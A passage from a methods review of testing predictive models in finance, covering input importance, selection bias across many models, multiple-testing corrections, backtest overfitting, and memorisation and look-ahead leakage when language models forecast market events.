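An input's importance also depends on what the model predicts. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *Relative valuation with machine learning*, used boosted trees to predict companies' valuation multiples instead of their returns. The most important inputs were measures of profitability, growth and efficiency, as discounted cash flow theory would suggest. In the return models, by contrast, accounting measures had ranked last of the four groups. The two rankings are compatible because an input that explains today's price need not predict next month's return.

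Geertsema and Lu's sample had 1,811,785 monthly observations of 16,201 companies, according to Scoop's *AI Better Equipped To Determine Company Values*. *(Out)smart the Peer Group in Market Comparison* (Staňková, 2024) gives the fullest comparison with other methods. It reports that Geertsema and Lu's median errors were between 29% and 32%, depending on the multiple, against 40% to 86% for traditional methods. Going from 10 inputs to 97 improved accuracy by only 7 percentage points. The other 87 inputs probably repeated much of the information in the first ten, so removing them one at a time and refitting the model would have made most of them look worthless.

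Geertsema and Lu also expressed each predicted multiple as a weighted average of other companies' multiples. A single decision tree predicts a company's multiple as the average multiple of the training companies in the same group, and a combination of trees gives more weight to companies that are often grouped with the one being valued. The weights measure comparability, so a valuer can use them to choose peers and check whether the companies with the largest weights are sensible peers.

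Staňková built a similar model for four common multiples, including price-earnings, from 31 inputs, one of which was the average multiple of the company's industry. This average ranked first for three of the four multiples when inputs were scored by how much the trees' splits of the companies on each input improved the fit in total, but 27th when they were scored by the number of splits. The model apparently used the industry average for a few large early splits and other inputs for many small refinements. The remaining industry multiples ranked low on both measures. Staňková's explanation is that they duplicated the first, so their low rank is not evidence that industry matters little.

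Her model's median errors were 6% to 8%. She attributes the improvement over Geertsema and Lu mainly to cleaner data. But she chose the test cases at random from all companies and years, so the model could learn from a company's multiples in 2014 and 2016 before valuing it in 2015. She also removed the highest and lowest tenth of the multiples, which is impossible in a real valuation, where the multiple is unknown. Both steps probably make the errors look smaller than they would be in practice, and the first may also raise the apparent importance of inputs that help the model recognise individual companies.

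### Importance and cause

An input can be important to a model without affecting the outcome. Suppose that y depends only on x₁, so that y = 2x₁ + noise, but the data contain only x₂. With the same correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, a regression on x₂ has an R² of 0.65, and removing x₂ reduces it to zero. But changing x₂ would not change y, because x₂ predicts y only through its correlation with x₁. None of the four methods can detect this.

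Similarly, high profitability may go with high multiples partly because good management produces both growth and profit. A company that raised this year's profit by cutting its research budget might lower its value. To estimate how a change in profitability affects value, a researcher needs an experiment or an event that changed profitability for unrelated reasons. Gu, Kelly and Xiu caution that machine learning does not identify economic mechanisms on its own.

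### Rankings from few cases

With few cases, the fitted model varies from sample to sample, and so does the ranking of its inputs. In the example, both inputs have a true weight of 1. A regression on 30 cases estimates the sum of the weights fairly well but their difference poorly, and in about a third of samples the two estimates differ by 0.8 or more. If they are 1.4 and 0.6, the model's R² on new data is still 0.79, almost the same as with the correct weights. But setting x₁ to its mean lowers R² by 0.39 and setting x₂ to its mean lowers it by 0.09, so one of two equally important inputs appears more than four times as important as the other. With 3,000 cases, the estimated weights would typically differ by only about 0.08.

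A dataset with many rows can contain less evidence than its size suggests. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had millions of monthly returns, but shares rise and fall together, and their test period contained only 360 months. A tester can check how stable a ranking of inputs is by resampling whole months or whole companies, refitting the model each time and counting how often the order changes. If two inputs regularly swap ranks, the data are not enough to tell which matters more. The same caution applies to ranking the components of an AI scoring system.

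Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025) offer a significance test that works for any type of model. They mask one input and compare the model's performance with and without it on each test case. They then apply a sign test, which in its basic form counts how often the model did better with the input. A useless input would help about as often as it hurt. With ten test cases, an input would have to help in at least nine to be significant at the 5% level, because eight or more successes out of ten happen by chance 5.5% of the time. The test concerns the median case, so it can miss an input that makes no difference to most companies but prevents a very large error on a few.

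## Choosing the best of many models: start-up funding and stock returns

Product Hunt is a website where companies present new products and users vote and comment on them. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested whether information about a launch can predict if the company will raise a Series A round within 18 months. A Series A is usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capital funds. The researchers collected 67,292 launches from 2019 to 2025 and matched the products' web addresses to a database of company funding. Only 528 launches, or 0.78%, were followed by a Series A within 18 months.

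The models used 61 inputs, such as the number of votes, the day's ranking and the size of the team. Ihlamur and colleagues divided the launches at random into three sets, keeping all of a company's launches in the same set. They trained the models on 47,071 launches, compared them on a validation set with 53 successes, and scored their final choice on a test set with 103 successes.

One of their main scores was average precision. To calculate it, a tester sorts the launches from the highest prediction to the lowest, then goes down the list and notes at each success what share of the launches so far were successes. The score is the average of these shares. If a list has two successes, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4 and the average precision is 0.75. A random order scores about the same as the success rate, which is 0.008 here. Successes near the top raise the score a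 lot. With 53 successes, one in first place adds at least 1/53, or 0.019, more than twice the score of a random order.

### The best of 144 models

Ihlamur and colleagues ran 144 experiments with logistic regression, three tree-based methods and combinations of these. Their final model averaged the predictions of three models that had done well on the validation set.

| Model | Average precision, validation | Average precision, test |
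|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| Logistic regression (baseline) | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Random order | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The researchers explain the fall from 0.126 to 0.037 as a result of selection. The model that ranks first out of 144 is probably both good and lucky, and its luck does not carry over to new launches. With only 53 successes, luck can make a large difference.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the baseline's score also fell by 45% and the researchers had tried only 20 logistic regressions. If the final model's score had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been 0.069 on the test set. The successes in the validation set may, by chance, have been easier to predict. The researchers had also used the validation set to decide when to stop training the tree models and to adjust one component's probabilities, so it had influenced the final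 model in ways other than selection.

The final model still beat the baseline on the test set. Ihlamur and colleagues resampled the 103 test successes 2,000 times and scored both models on each resample. The final model had the higher average precision every time, and the 95% interval for its lead was 0.004 to 0.039. Five of its 50 highest-ranked launches led to a Series A, compared with one of the baseline's top 50.

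If the researchers chose their models without using the test set, selection can't explain this lead. They say they decided to average the top three models before looking at any test results. Their experiment log doesn't quite match that rule, since one of the three tied for seventh in validation. But they report similar test results for averages of five and eight models, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

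An inflated validation score can also distort comparisons with models that did not go through the same selection. Ihlamur and colleagues gave rounded launch figures to three of Google's Gemini language models, without training them on the task. The best scored 0.034 on the validation set. The researchers report that their final model scored more than three times as high, but that ratio uses the final model's inflated validation score. The final model's test score was 0.037, barely higher than Gemini's 0.034, though Gemini might also have done worse on the test set. The researchers acknowledge that they compared a heavily tuned model with untuned ones.

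### How well a worthless rule can do

Suppose an investor scores 30 firms with 144 worthless, independent rules and keeps the one whose ranking has the highest rank correlation, ρ, with the firms' later returns. For a single worthless rule, ρ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.19 with 30 firms. The highest of 144 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would give a ρ of 0.49. The exact figure is slightly lower, about 0.47, because ρ cannot exceed 1 and so has thinner tails than a normal distribution.

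| Worthless rules tried | Average ρ of the best rule, 30 firms | Average ρ of the best rule, 300 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 144 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Someone who saw only the winning rule would calculate a p-value of about 0.009 and might well invest because of it. In new samples of 30 firms, the rule's ρ would average zero. This is the same problem as finding one significant correlation among thirty takeovers, except that here the other 143 results may never be published.

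Much of the inflation in the best ρ comes from the first few rules tried. The best of ten rules has a ρ of 0.29 on average, while going from 144 rules to 1,000 adds only 0.09. Having ten times as many firms reduces the inflation far more than trying fewer rules.

Real models are rarely independent. If the 144 rules were small variations on ten ideas, the best ρ would be closer to 0.29 than to 0.47. Many of the 144 experiments in PHBench were near-copies of one another, and more than a dozen scored zero on every measure, apparently because the runs failed. The search therefore amounted to fewer than 144 independent models, though the exact number is unknown.

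### Ninety-seven published predictors of returns

Finance researchers have searched the same records of US share prices for decades, and journals prefer to publish the predictors that worked. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how these predictors performed afterwards. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

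| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.58% | – |
| After the sample but before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages.

McLean and Pontiff use the middle period, which lasted 56 months on average, to separate luck from mispricing. If a predictor worked only by luck, its return should vanish as soon as the original sample ends. If it worked because investors were mispricing shares, its return should shrink after publication, as other investors learn of the mistake and trade on it. If the return is instead a reward for taking risk, publication should make no difference.

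McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as an upper limit on statistical bias, because some traders may have discovered the predictor early or read a draft of the study. The other 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of investors who learned from the publication.

Other evidence supports the role of trading. After publication, returns were lower for predictors that relied on shares that were cheap and easy to trade. Trading volume rose in the shares involved, and short selling increased in those that were overpriced according to the predictors. To check whether returns had simply declined over time as trading became cheaper, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors only with others in the same month. The falls in monthly returns were still 0.18 percentage points before publication and 0.31 after it.

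For the first 12 months after the original samples ended, returns were about as high as before. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 points. If luck alone explained the 26% fall, returns should have dropped immediately, so the delay suggests that early trading may account for some of it. However, McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

### Stricter thresholds or pooled evidence

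Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, addressed the same problem by requiring stronger evidence. They catalogued 316 factors from 313 papers. The great majority of these factors had passed the usual test, a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) of about 2. A worthless factor passes that test about one time in twenty.

Harvey and colleagues applied three standard corrections and illustrated them with ten invented tests that all pass the usual threshold. The three smallest p-values are 0.05% or less, the next two are 0.60% and 0.84%, and the largest is 4.66%.

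| Correction | What it keeps below 5% | Tests that pass, out of ten | t-statistic needed with 316 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The error rate of each test | 10 | 1.96 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false discovery | 3 | 3.78 |
| Holm | The chance of any false discovery | 4 | 3.64 |
| Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY) | The expected share of discoveries that are false | 6 | 2.78 |

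Bonferroni divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value must be below 0.5%. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success: 5%/10 for the first, 5%/9 for the second and so on. The fourth p-value, 0.60%, is below 5%/7, but the fifth, 0.84%, is just above 5%/6, so the procedure stops. BHY is more lenient because it allows some false discoveries, as long as they are a small share of all discoveries.

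These thresholds still ignore factors that researchers tried and never published, which Harvey and colleagues estimate make up 71% of all attempts. Accounting for them raises the BHY threshold to 3.18 and Bonferroni's to 4.01. They recommend a t-statistic of at least 3 for a new factor, though somewhat lower for one derived from economic theory. They conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

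Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They rebuilt 153 factors with data from 93 countries and calculated how many had a statistically significant return. They started from an earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of factors had one.

| Cumulative change | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
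| Result of Hou, Xue and Zhang | 35% |
| Longer US sample, more factors and different construction | 55.6% |
| Exclude factors that were not significant in the original papers | 61.3% |
| Adjust returns for market risk | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
| Use the authors' own statistical model instead | 82.4% |

The largest changes are unrelated to the number of tests. Adjusting for market risk added 21 percentage points, while the standard correction removed only 7. The risk adjustment is reasonable, because a strategy that buys low-risk shares may earn little in total and still earn more than its risk would justify. But it changes the outcome being tested, so the 35% and the 82.4% measure different things.

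Jensen and colleagues' own model is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that a factor's true return is probably near zero, and pulls each estimate towards zero accordingly. In the simplest version, true returns vary around zero with variance τ² and estimates have an error variance of σ². Then

best estimate = measured return × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, the best estimate is half the measured return. We should therefore expect even a genuine factor's return to decline somewhat after the original sample, and a fall of 26% would be normal if τ² were nearly three times σ². Jensen and colleagues found that actual returns fell somewhat more than their model predicted, and they say the extra decline could be due to trading or to data mining.

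The model also counts evidence for one factor as evidence for similar ones. Jensen and colleagues sort the 153 factors into 13 themes. If a dozen ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns in many countries, each makes the others more believable. In Harvey and colleagues' corrections, each additional factor raises the threshold for the rest or leaves it roughly unchanged. They acknowledge that the corrections can be too strict when the tests are correlated.

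The pooled approach is more convincing for factors that resemble many others and have data from other countries, while the higher threshold suits a new factor unlike any other. Jensen and colleagues count a factor as replicated if its return is reliably above zero, even if it is half what the original study reported. Their 82.4% replication rate is therefore compatible with the large falls in returns that McLean and Pontiff found. Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, but the team has published its data and code.

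### Test sets and counts of trials

The simplest protection is to set some cases aside and score only the final model on them, as Ihlamur and colleagues did. They also keep the test outcomes private and score other teams' submissions themselves. But a test set gives an unbiased score only for a model chosen without it. If 144 teams submit models and readers look only at the winner's test score, that score will be inflated too.

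A finance researcher who sets aside the last ten years of share prices usually knows roughly what happened in them. Harvey and colleagues therefore argue that a real out-of-sample test needs future data.

A test set also shares any flaw in how the researchers collected the data, so a good test score is not evidence that the flaw is harmless. In PHBench, the team members' follower counts date from 2026, not from the launch, and people whose companies raised money may have gained followers as a result. Removing both follower inputs lowered an earlier model's average precision from 0.113 to 0.105 on the validation set. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Ihlamur and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on the test set.

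A small sample may have no firms to spare for a separate test. An investor who sets aside ten of 30 firms has only 20 left for building the model, and needs a ρ of at least 0.65 on those ten for a significant result.

Another remedy is to report every model tried. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts and academics rarely do this, so investors can't judge how much of a backtest's performance comes from selection. PHBench, which lists all its experiments, is a welcome exception. Even an honest count will usually miss informal trials, such as an idea a researcher dropped after glancing at a chart.

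If we know how many rules were tested, we can correct the significance threshold, but the correction cannot make up for a small sample. With 144 rules and 30 firms, the Bonferroni correction requires a rank correlation (ρ) of about 0.61. A rule with a true ρ of 0.3, which would be useful to an investor, would reach that threshold only about one time in fifty.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

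Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a test of the selection process itself. It estimates how often the model that looks best on one half of the data does worse than the median model on the other half. The steps are:

1. Record the result of every model tried in every period, such as its daily profit or loss.
2. Divide the periods into an even number of equal blocks, for example 16.
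3. Take half of the blocks for choosing a model and the other half for testing it. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each division, find the model that did best in the first half and its rank among all the models in the second.
5. Calculate the share of divisions in which that model ranked below the median.

This share is the probability of backtest overfitting. It is close to zero if the best model in one half is usually among the best in the other, and around 50% if choosing the best model works no better than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this probability exceeds 5%.

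Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the method on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. They searched for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of purchase day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 1.27 a year, and by a conventional test, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%, even though the prices had no pattern to find. The probability of overfitting was 55%, and the chosen rule had a negative Sharpe ratio in 53% of the second halves. They then added a real monthly pattern to the prices. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

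In another of their simulations, which uses worthless models, the probability is close to 100% because they forced every model's average return over the whole period to be exactly zero. A model that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other. A real worthless model's returns don't have to average exactly zero over the period.

The method needs results for every model tried. Leaving out failures makes the estimated probability of overfitting too low, and so does adding hopeless models that make the chosen one look good by comparison. A high probability does not prove that the chosen model is bad. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner in one half will often fall below the median in the other, even though any of them would make money. The method also cannot detect look-ahead bias or unrealistic trading costs, because they affect both halves alike.

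Testers could adapt the method to start-ups by dividing firms, rather than time periods, into blocks. But with 30 firms, each half would have only 15, and the thousands of divisions would all reuse the same 30 outcomes. Bailey and colleagues warn against picking whichever model or search gives the lowest probability of overfitting, because that would be another search for the best result on the same data.

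## Testing language models on events they may remember

*What survives honest evaluation* (2026) describes a trading strategy that was deliberately given future information and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. Two standard checks for overfitting, including the probability of backtest overfitting, failed to detect this extreme leak.

A tester can keep later information out of an ordinary statistical model by controlling the data used to fit it. A large language model, however, has already been trained on huge amounts of text, up to a date called its training cutoff. If a tester asks it to forecast share returns for 2020, that text may include news reports of those returns.

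Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, distinguish between a model remembering events from its training and a model searching the web during the test and finding pages written or edited after the forecast date. A tester can turn off the search, but the model still has what it learned in training.

### What GPT-4o recalled

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much economic data a model could reproduce from memory. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023, by giving it only the name of a statistic and a date and asking for the value. In a separate test, they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date. The data ran from 1990 to early 2025.

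| Test | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, share correct | 81% | 46% |
| Year of the headlines, share correct | 98% | 29% |
| Exact date of the headlines, share correct | 47% | 8% |

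Some scores show the effect of memory more clearly than others. When the researchers also supplied the S&P 500's two previous closes, the average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. These errors are similar because repeating the previous day's close gives a nearly correct answer. But GPT-4o got the direction right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it.

Recall was better for well-known companies. For month-end share prices between 2014 and the cutoff, the average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest. A backtest could therefore make a model look better at forecasting large companies because more people had written about them.

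Memory can also affect tasks that do not look like forecasts. A model may rate the tone of a 2007 article about housing as more negative because its training text covers the 2008 crash. Copying a reported figure from the article is safer, since the right answer does not depend on what happened later.

### Instructions and hidden names

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When they put this instruction only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), accuracy was 97.6% for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. When they repeated it in the question itself, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13.

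The lower score does not prove that the second instruction worked. GPT-4o may have forecast without using what it had memorised, or it may still have drawn on that memory while giving the sort of answer a forecaster in 2010 would have given. A correct answer can likewise come from skill or from recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the answers alone cannot show whether the model used recall, and that the same is true of a model retrained to "forget", unless someone can inspect what the retraining removed. Their proof allows for any possible behaviour by the model, but in practice 98% accuracy on economic growth is hard to explain by anything except memory.

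Asking the model what it knows is not reliable either. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rate decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the 1,340 facts that simple rules could not guess, compared with about 27% by chance. Yet it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For example, answering as of December 2020, it "predicted" that Intel's shares would close January 2021 at $55.51, which was exactly right.

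Another approach is to hide names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, places, numbers and dates from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in all 74 Apple calls, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. It did much worse with single headlines, naming the right company 7.5% of the time among the largest companies, compared with 1.4% by chance.

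Hiding more details about a company makes it harder to identify, but also removes information needed to forecast without relying on memorized outcomes. Even when a model can't identify the company, its forecast may still reflect training data about what happened to the industry that year.

A model may recall an outcome without using it in a forecast. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), gpt-6-luna was given undated economic data from 147 months and named the exact month in 81% of queries. Its recall of the consumer confidence index contained small errors. If it had relied on memory, those errors should have carried over into its forecasts, but the researchers found no sign of them.

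### A test for recall in forecasts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a general test of whether memory affects a model's forecasts. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023, using 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The steps are:

1. Give the model a company's name and a date, with no headline, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. It may answer only "up", "down" or "unknown".
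2. Read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The recall score L is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down", so it is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it answers "unknown".
3. In a separate query, show the model the previous day's headline and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Record the forecast F as 1, 0 or −1.
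4. Fit a regression across all the cases, with adjustments for each company and each date:

   next-day return = aF + bL + c(F × L)

5. Repeat the regression on events after the training cutoff, where there should be nothing to recall.

If c is positive, the forecasts are more strongly related to returns where the recall score is high, as one would expect if memory were helping.

In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and that date, Llama put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. Counting its reading of the Kodak headline as a successful forecast in a backtest would therefore provide very little evidence that it can forecast, because it may have remembered the rise.

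Across all the headlines, a was 0.14 percentage points and c was 0.16, and c was statistically significant. A forecast one step more positive therefore went with a next-day return 0.14 points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. Gao and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when Llama used earnings calls to forecast companies' capital spending.

This is good evidence of leakage, though a positive c could have another explanation. Llama's recall scores were highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far, and journalists write more about dramatic days. Good and bad headlines might go with larger returns on those days even if the model remembered nothing. The adjustments for company and date account for differences in average returns, but not in how strongly shares react to news.

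In the repeat on 2024 headlines, the recall score L was below 0.0001 in every case, which is strong evidence that it measures exposure during training. But because L was almost constant at zero, the regression had little chance of estimating c, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence by itself.

The test also doesn't estimate how much of the measured skill comes from memory. Llama's forecasts still worked on the 2024 headlines, after the cutoff. A forecast one step higher went with a return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.21 before the cutoff. The link was stronger in the later period, perhaps because market conditions had changed, so a tester who only compared the two periods would have seen no sign of leakage.

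The recall score measures whether the model commits to an answer, even a wrong one. Qian and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell to about chance for facts after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5 has the opposite problem. It was correct on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, so the test could miss leakage in a model like it.

### Searches that return later pages

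A search engine's date filter, which should in principle block the second channel, often lets later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 393 forecasting questions that had already resolved, limiting Google searches to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41% at least one page gave away the answer.

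Later information got in through four routes:

- Publishers had updated old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carried links to new ones. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages gave the answer by omission. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, which settled whether one would begin by 2024.
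- Some pages had the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then used the Brier score to measure how leaks affected forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. They used only questions for which a search had revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

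Timing errors of a few hours can distort a backtest too. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and sold them short after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to closing prices by calendar date, but many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so those trades used news that was not yet available. The rule lost 0.07% per trade when Wang matched headlines by publication time and used the next opening price.

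### Using only events after the cutoff

The simplest way to rule out memory is to test the model on events after its training cutoff. However, cutoffs are generally less than a year old, so such a test can cover only a few months, according to *Backtesting with LLMs* by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Testing on earlier events requires an older and weaker model.

The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Developers sometimes adjust a model after its main training, which could add later information, though FutureSearch has never seen this in its own tests. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring when a model's knowledge ends before choosing the test period.

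A short test period again leaves few cases. Suppose a model forecasts whether one monthly statistic will rise or fall, and each is equally likely. After a year there are 12 cases, and the model must get at least 10 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level, because random guessing would get nine or more right 7% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would get 10 or more right only about a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from random guessing with 80% power would take roughly 190 cases, or 16 years of monthly figures.

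A small sample can show a drop from near-perfect recall to guessing, but not a modest loss of skill. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of reporting results from before the cutoff and adding a few later cases as a check. Their own 40% figure for GPT-4o's accuracy on economic growth after its real cutoff comes from only six quarters.

Testing many companies at once only partly helps, because their shares move together. Wang also found that two runs of the same trading model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Yet short tests are normal. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Henry Zhang (2026) audited papers on trading with language models and found that the median test period was 12 months and about a quarter of the periods were six months or less.

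### Date-limited models and stored pages

Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before a fixed date, then test it on many years of later events that its training data doesn't cover. But each new cutoff date requires another model, and training a large one is expensive, so the existing ones are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their accuracy was between 25% and 30%, close to chance, both before and after their cutoffs. The models showed no sign of leakage, but they also seemed to have learned very little about events before their cutoffs. Poor forecasts from one of them are therefore weak evidence about how well a leading model could forecast.

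Gao and colleagues mention a newer date-limited model with 4 billion parameters. FutureSearch favours a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model on data up to 2019 and ask it to predict events such as Covid-19.

To prevent a model from finding the outcome through search, FutureSearch stores web pages before the outcome is known. When it writes a forecasting question, its software collects everything it can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. In later tests, the forecasting model searches this collection instead of the internet. A set of about 150 questions required about 1.5 million pages, and a second set of 1,500 questions required about 15 million.

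Nobody can build such a collection after the event, and it doesn't stop a model from remembering the outcome. As developers release models with later training cutoffs, the old questions stop being a fair test of the newer models. The order of the search results may also leak information about the outcome. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's published system sorted the stored pages by live Google rankings, which may favour pages that later proved important.

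FutureSearch's questions resolve within months, but its company forecasts run to 2030 and 2035, and it warns that accuracy on the questions does not carry over directly to the forecasts. Prospective tests avoid both channels. One such test recorded forecasts for thirty Kickstarter campaigns before the campaigns closed. FutureSearch started another in August 2025, when it forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 and built a paper portfolio from the results. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 26.6%, against 16.9% for the index. This result is encouraging, but it covers one portfolio over nine months and was reported by the company that sells the forecasts.

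### A checklist for studies

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, and 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias. They propose five requirements, each of which a study either passes or fails:

| Requirement | What the study must do |
|---|---|
| Temporal sanitation | Use only information available at each decision date, and disclose the latest date in the model's training data |
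| Dynamic universe construction | Choose from the firms that existed at each date, including those that later failed or merged |
| Rationale robustness | Trace the model's factual claims to dated sources, and check whether its answers change properly when company names do |
| Epistemic calibration | Let the model express uncertainty or decline to answer, and count that as a valid result |
| Realistic implementation constraints | Deduct trading and computing costs, and allow for the delay before each trade |

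A study that fails any of these requirements can still serve as a proof of concept, but Kong and colleagues would not accept it as evidence that a system will make money. They acknowledge that historical data of the required quality is expensive, but say researchers without it should make narrower claims. The first requirement is difficult even for wealthy groups, because outsiders often cannot find out what data a commercial model was trained on. But most studies do not try to meet it. Zhang found 51 papers whose test period might overlap with the model's training data, and 50 of them did not control for the overlap.

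### How much measured skill disappears

Qian and colleagues found the largest loss in the 2026 studies. When they told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its accuracy was 83% on facts from before its knowledge cutoff and 39% on later ones. Its lead over chance shrank by about four-fifths. This was close to a worst case, since the model had to give exact published figures with no evidence to reason from.

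Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, found a much smaller loss of accuracy on general forecasting questions. Their system splits a model's explanation into claims, checks when each became public, and builds the final forecast only from claims that pass. Compared with ordinary date-filtered search, this removed more than 80% of the leaked content, weighted by its influence on the forecast. Accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. But the system checks only the reasons the model writes down. The same model makes the final forecast and may still remember the answer, so the small loss is weak evidence that memory contributed little.

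*TradingMoE* (2026) also reports a limited effect. Its developers replaced the language model in their trading system with one released in 2024 and repeated a 2025 cryptocurrency test. Performance fell only modestly. However, they were testing their own product, and the two language models differed in more than their training dates.

Wang's results suggest that even strong recall need not produce trading profits. Given no data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual shares had moved during 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. Wang ran six models through simulated trading in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and all six may have read about the first two years. In 91 runs, none earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common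 investment styles would explain. Some runs hid company names and dates, which would have made recall harder, and a year of trading is too short to rule out a moderate advantage.

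## An AI score for start-up investments compared with their results

DealsFlow is an AI system that reads pitch decks, the slides a start-up shows to investors, and scores each company out of 100. Sapphire Capital Partners, a fund manager in London and Belfast, uses it for the initial screening of applications. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, ran the system on the old applications of companies that Sapphire had funded and compared the scores with how the investments turned out. Better investments tended to have higher scores. However, many of the investments were too recent to have failed, and the system searched the present-day web, which may have revealed the outcomes.

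### Six ratings, a cap and a second review

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna reads the deck together with the results of up to ten web searches and the company's entry at Companies House, the UK company register. It rates the company from 0 to 100 in six categories, and ordinary code computes the weighted average:

score = (vision + 1.5 × market + 1.5 × financials + 2 × founders + 1.5 × traction + 1.5 × differentiation) / 9

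Traction means evidence of demand, such as sales or signed customers, and differentiation means the company's edge over its rivals. Sapphire's investment committee agreed on the weights, and Tang and Carson did not adjust them to fit the past investments. The scores are therefore not inflated by choosing the best of many models.

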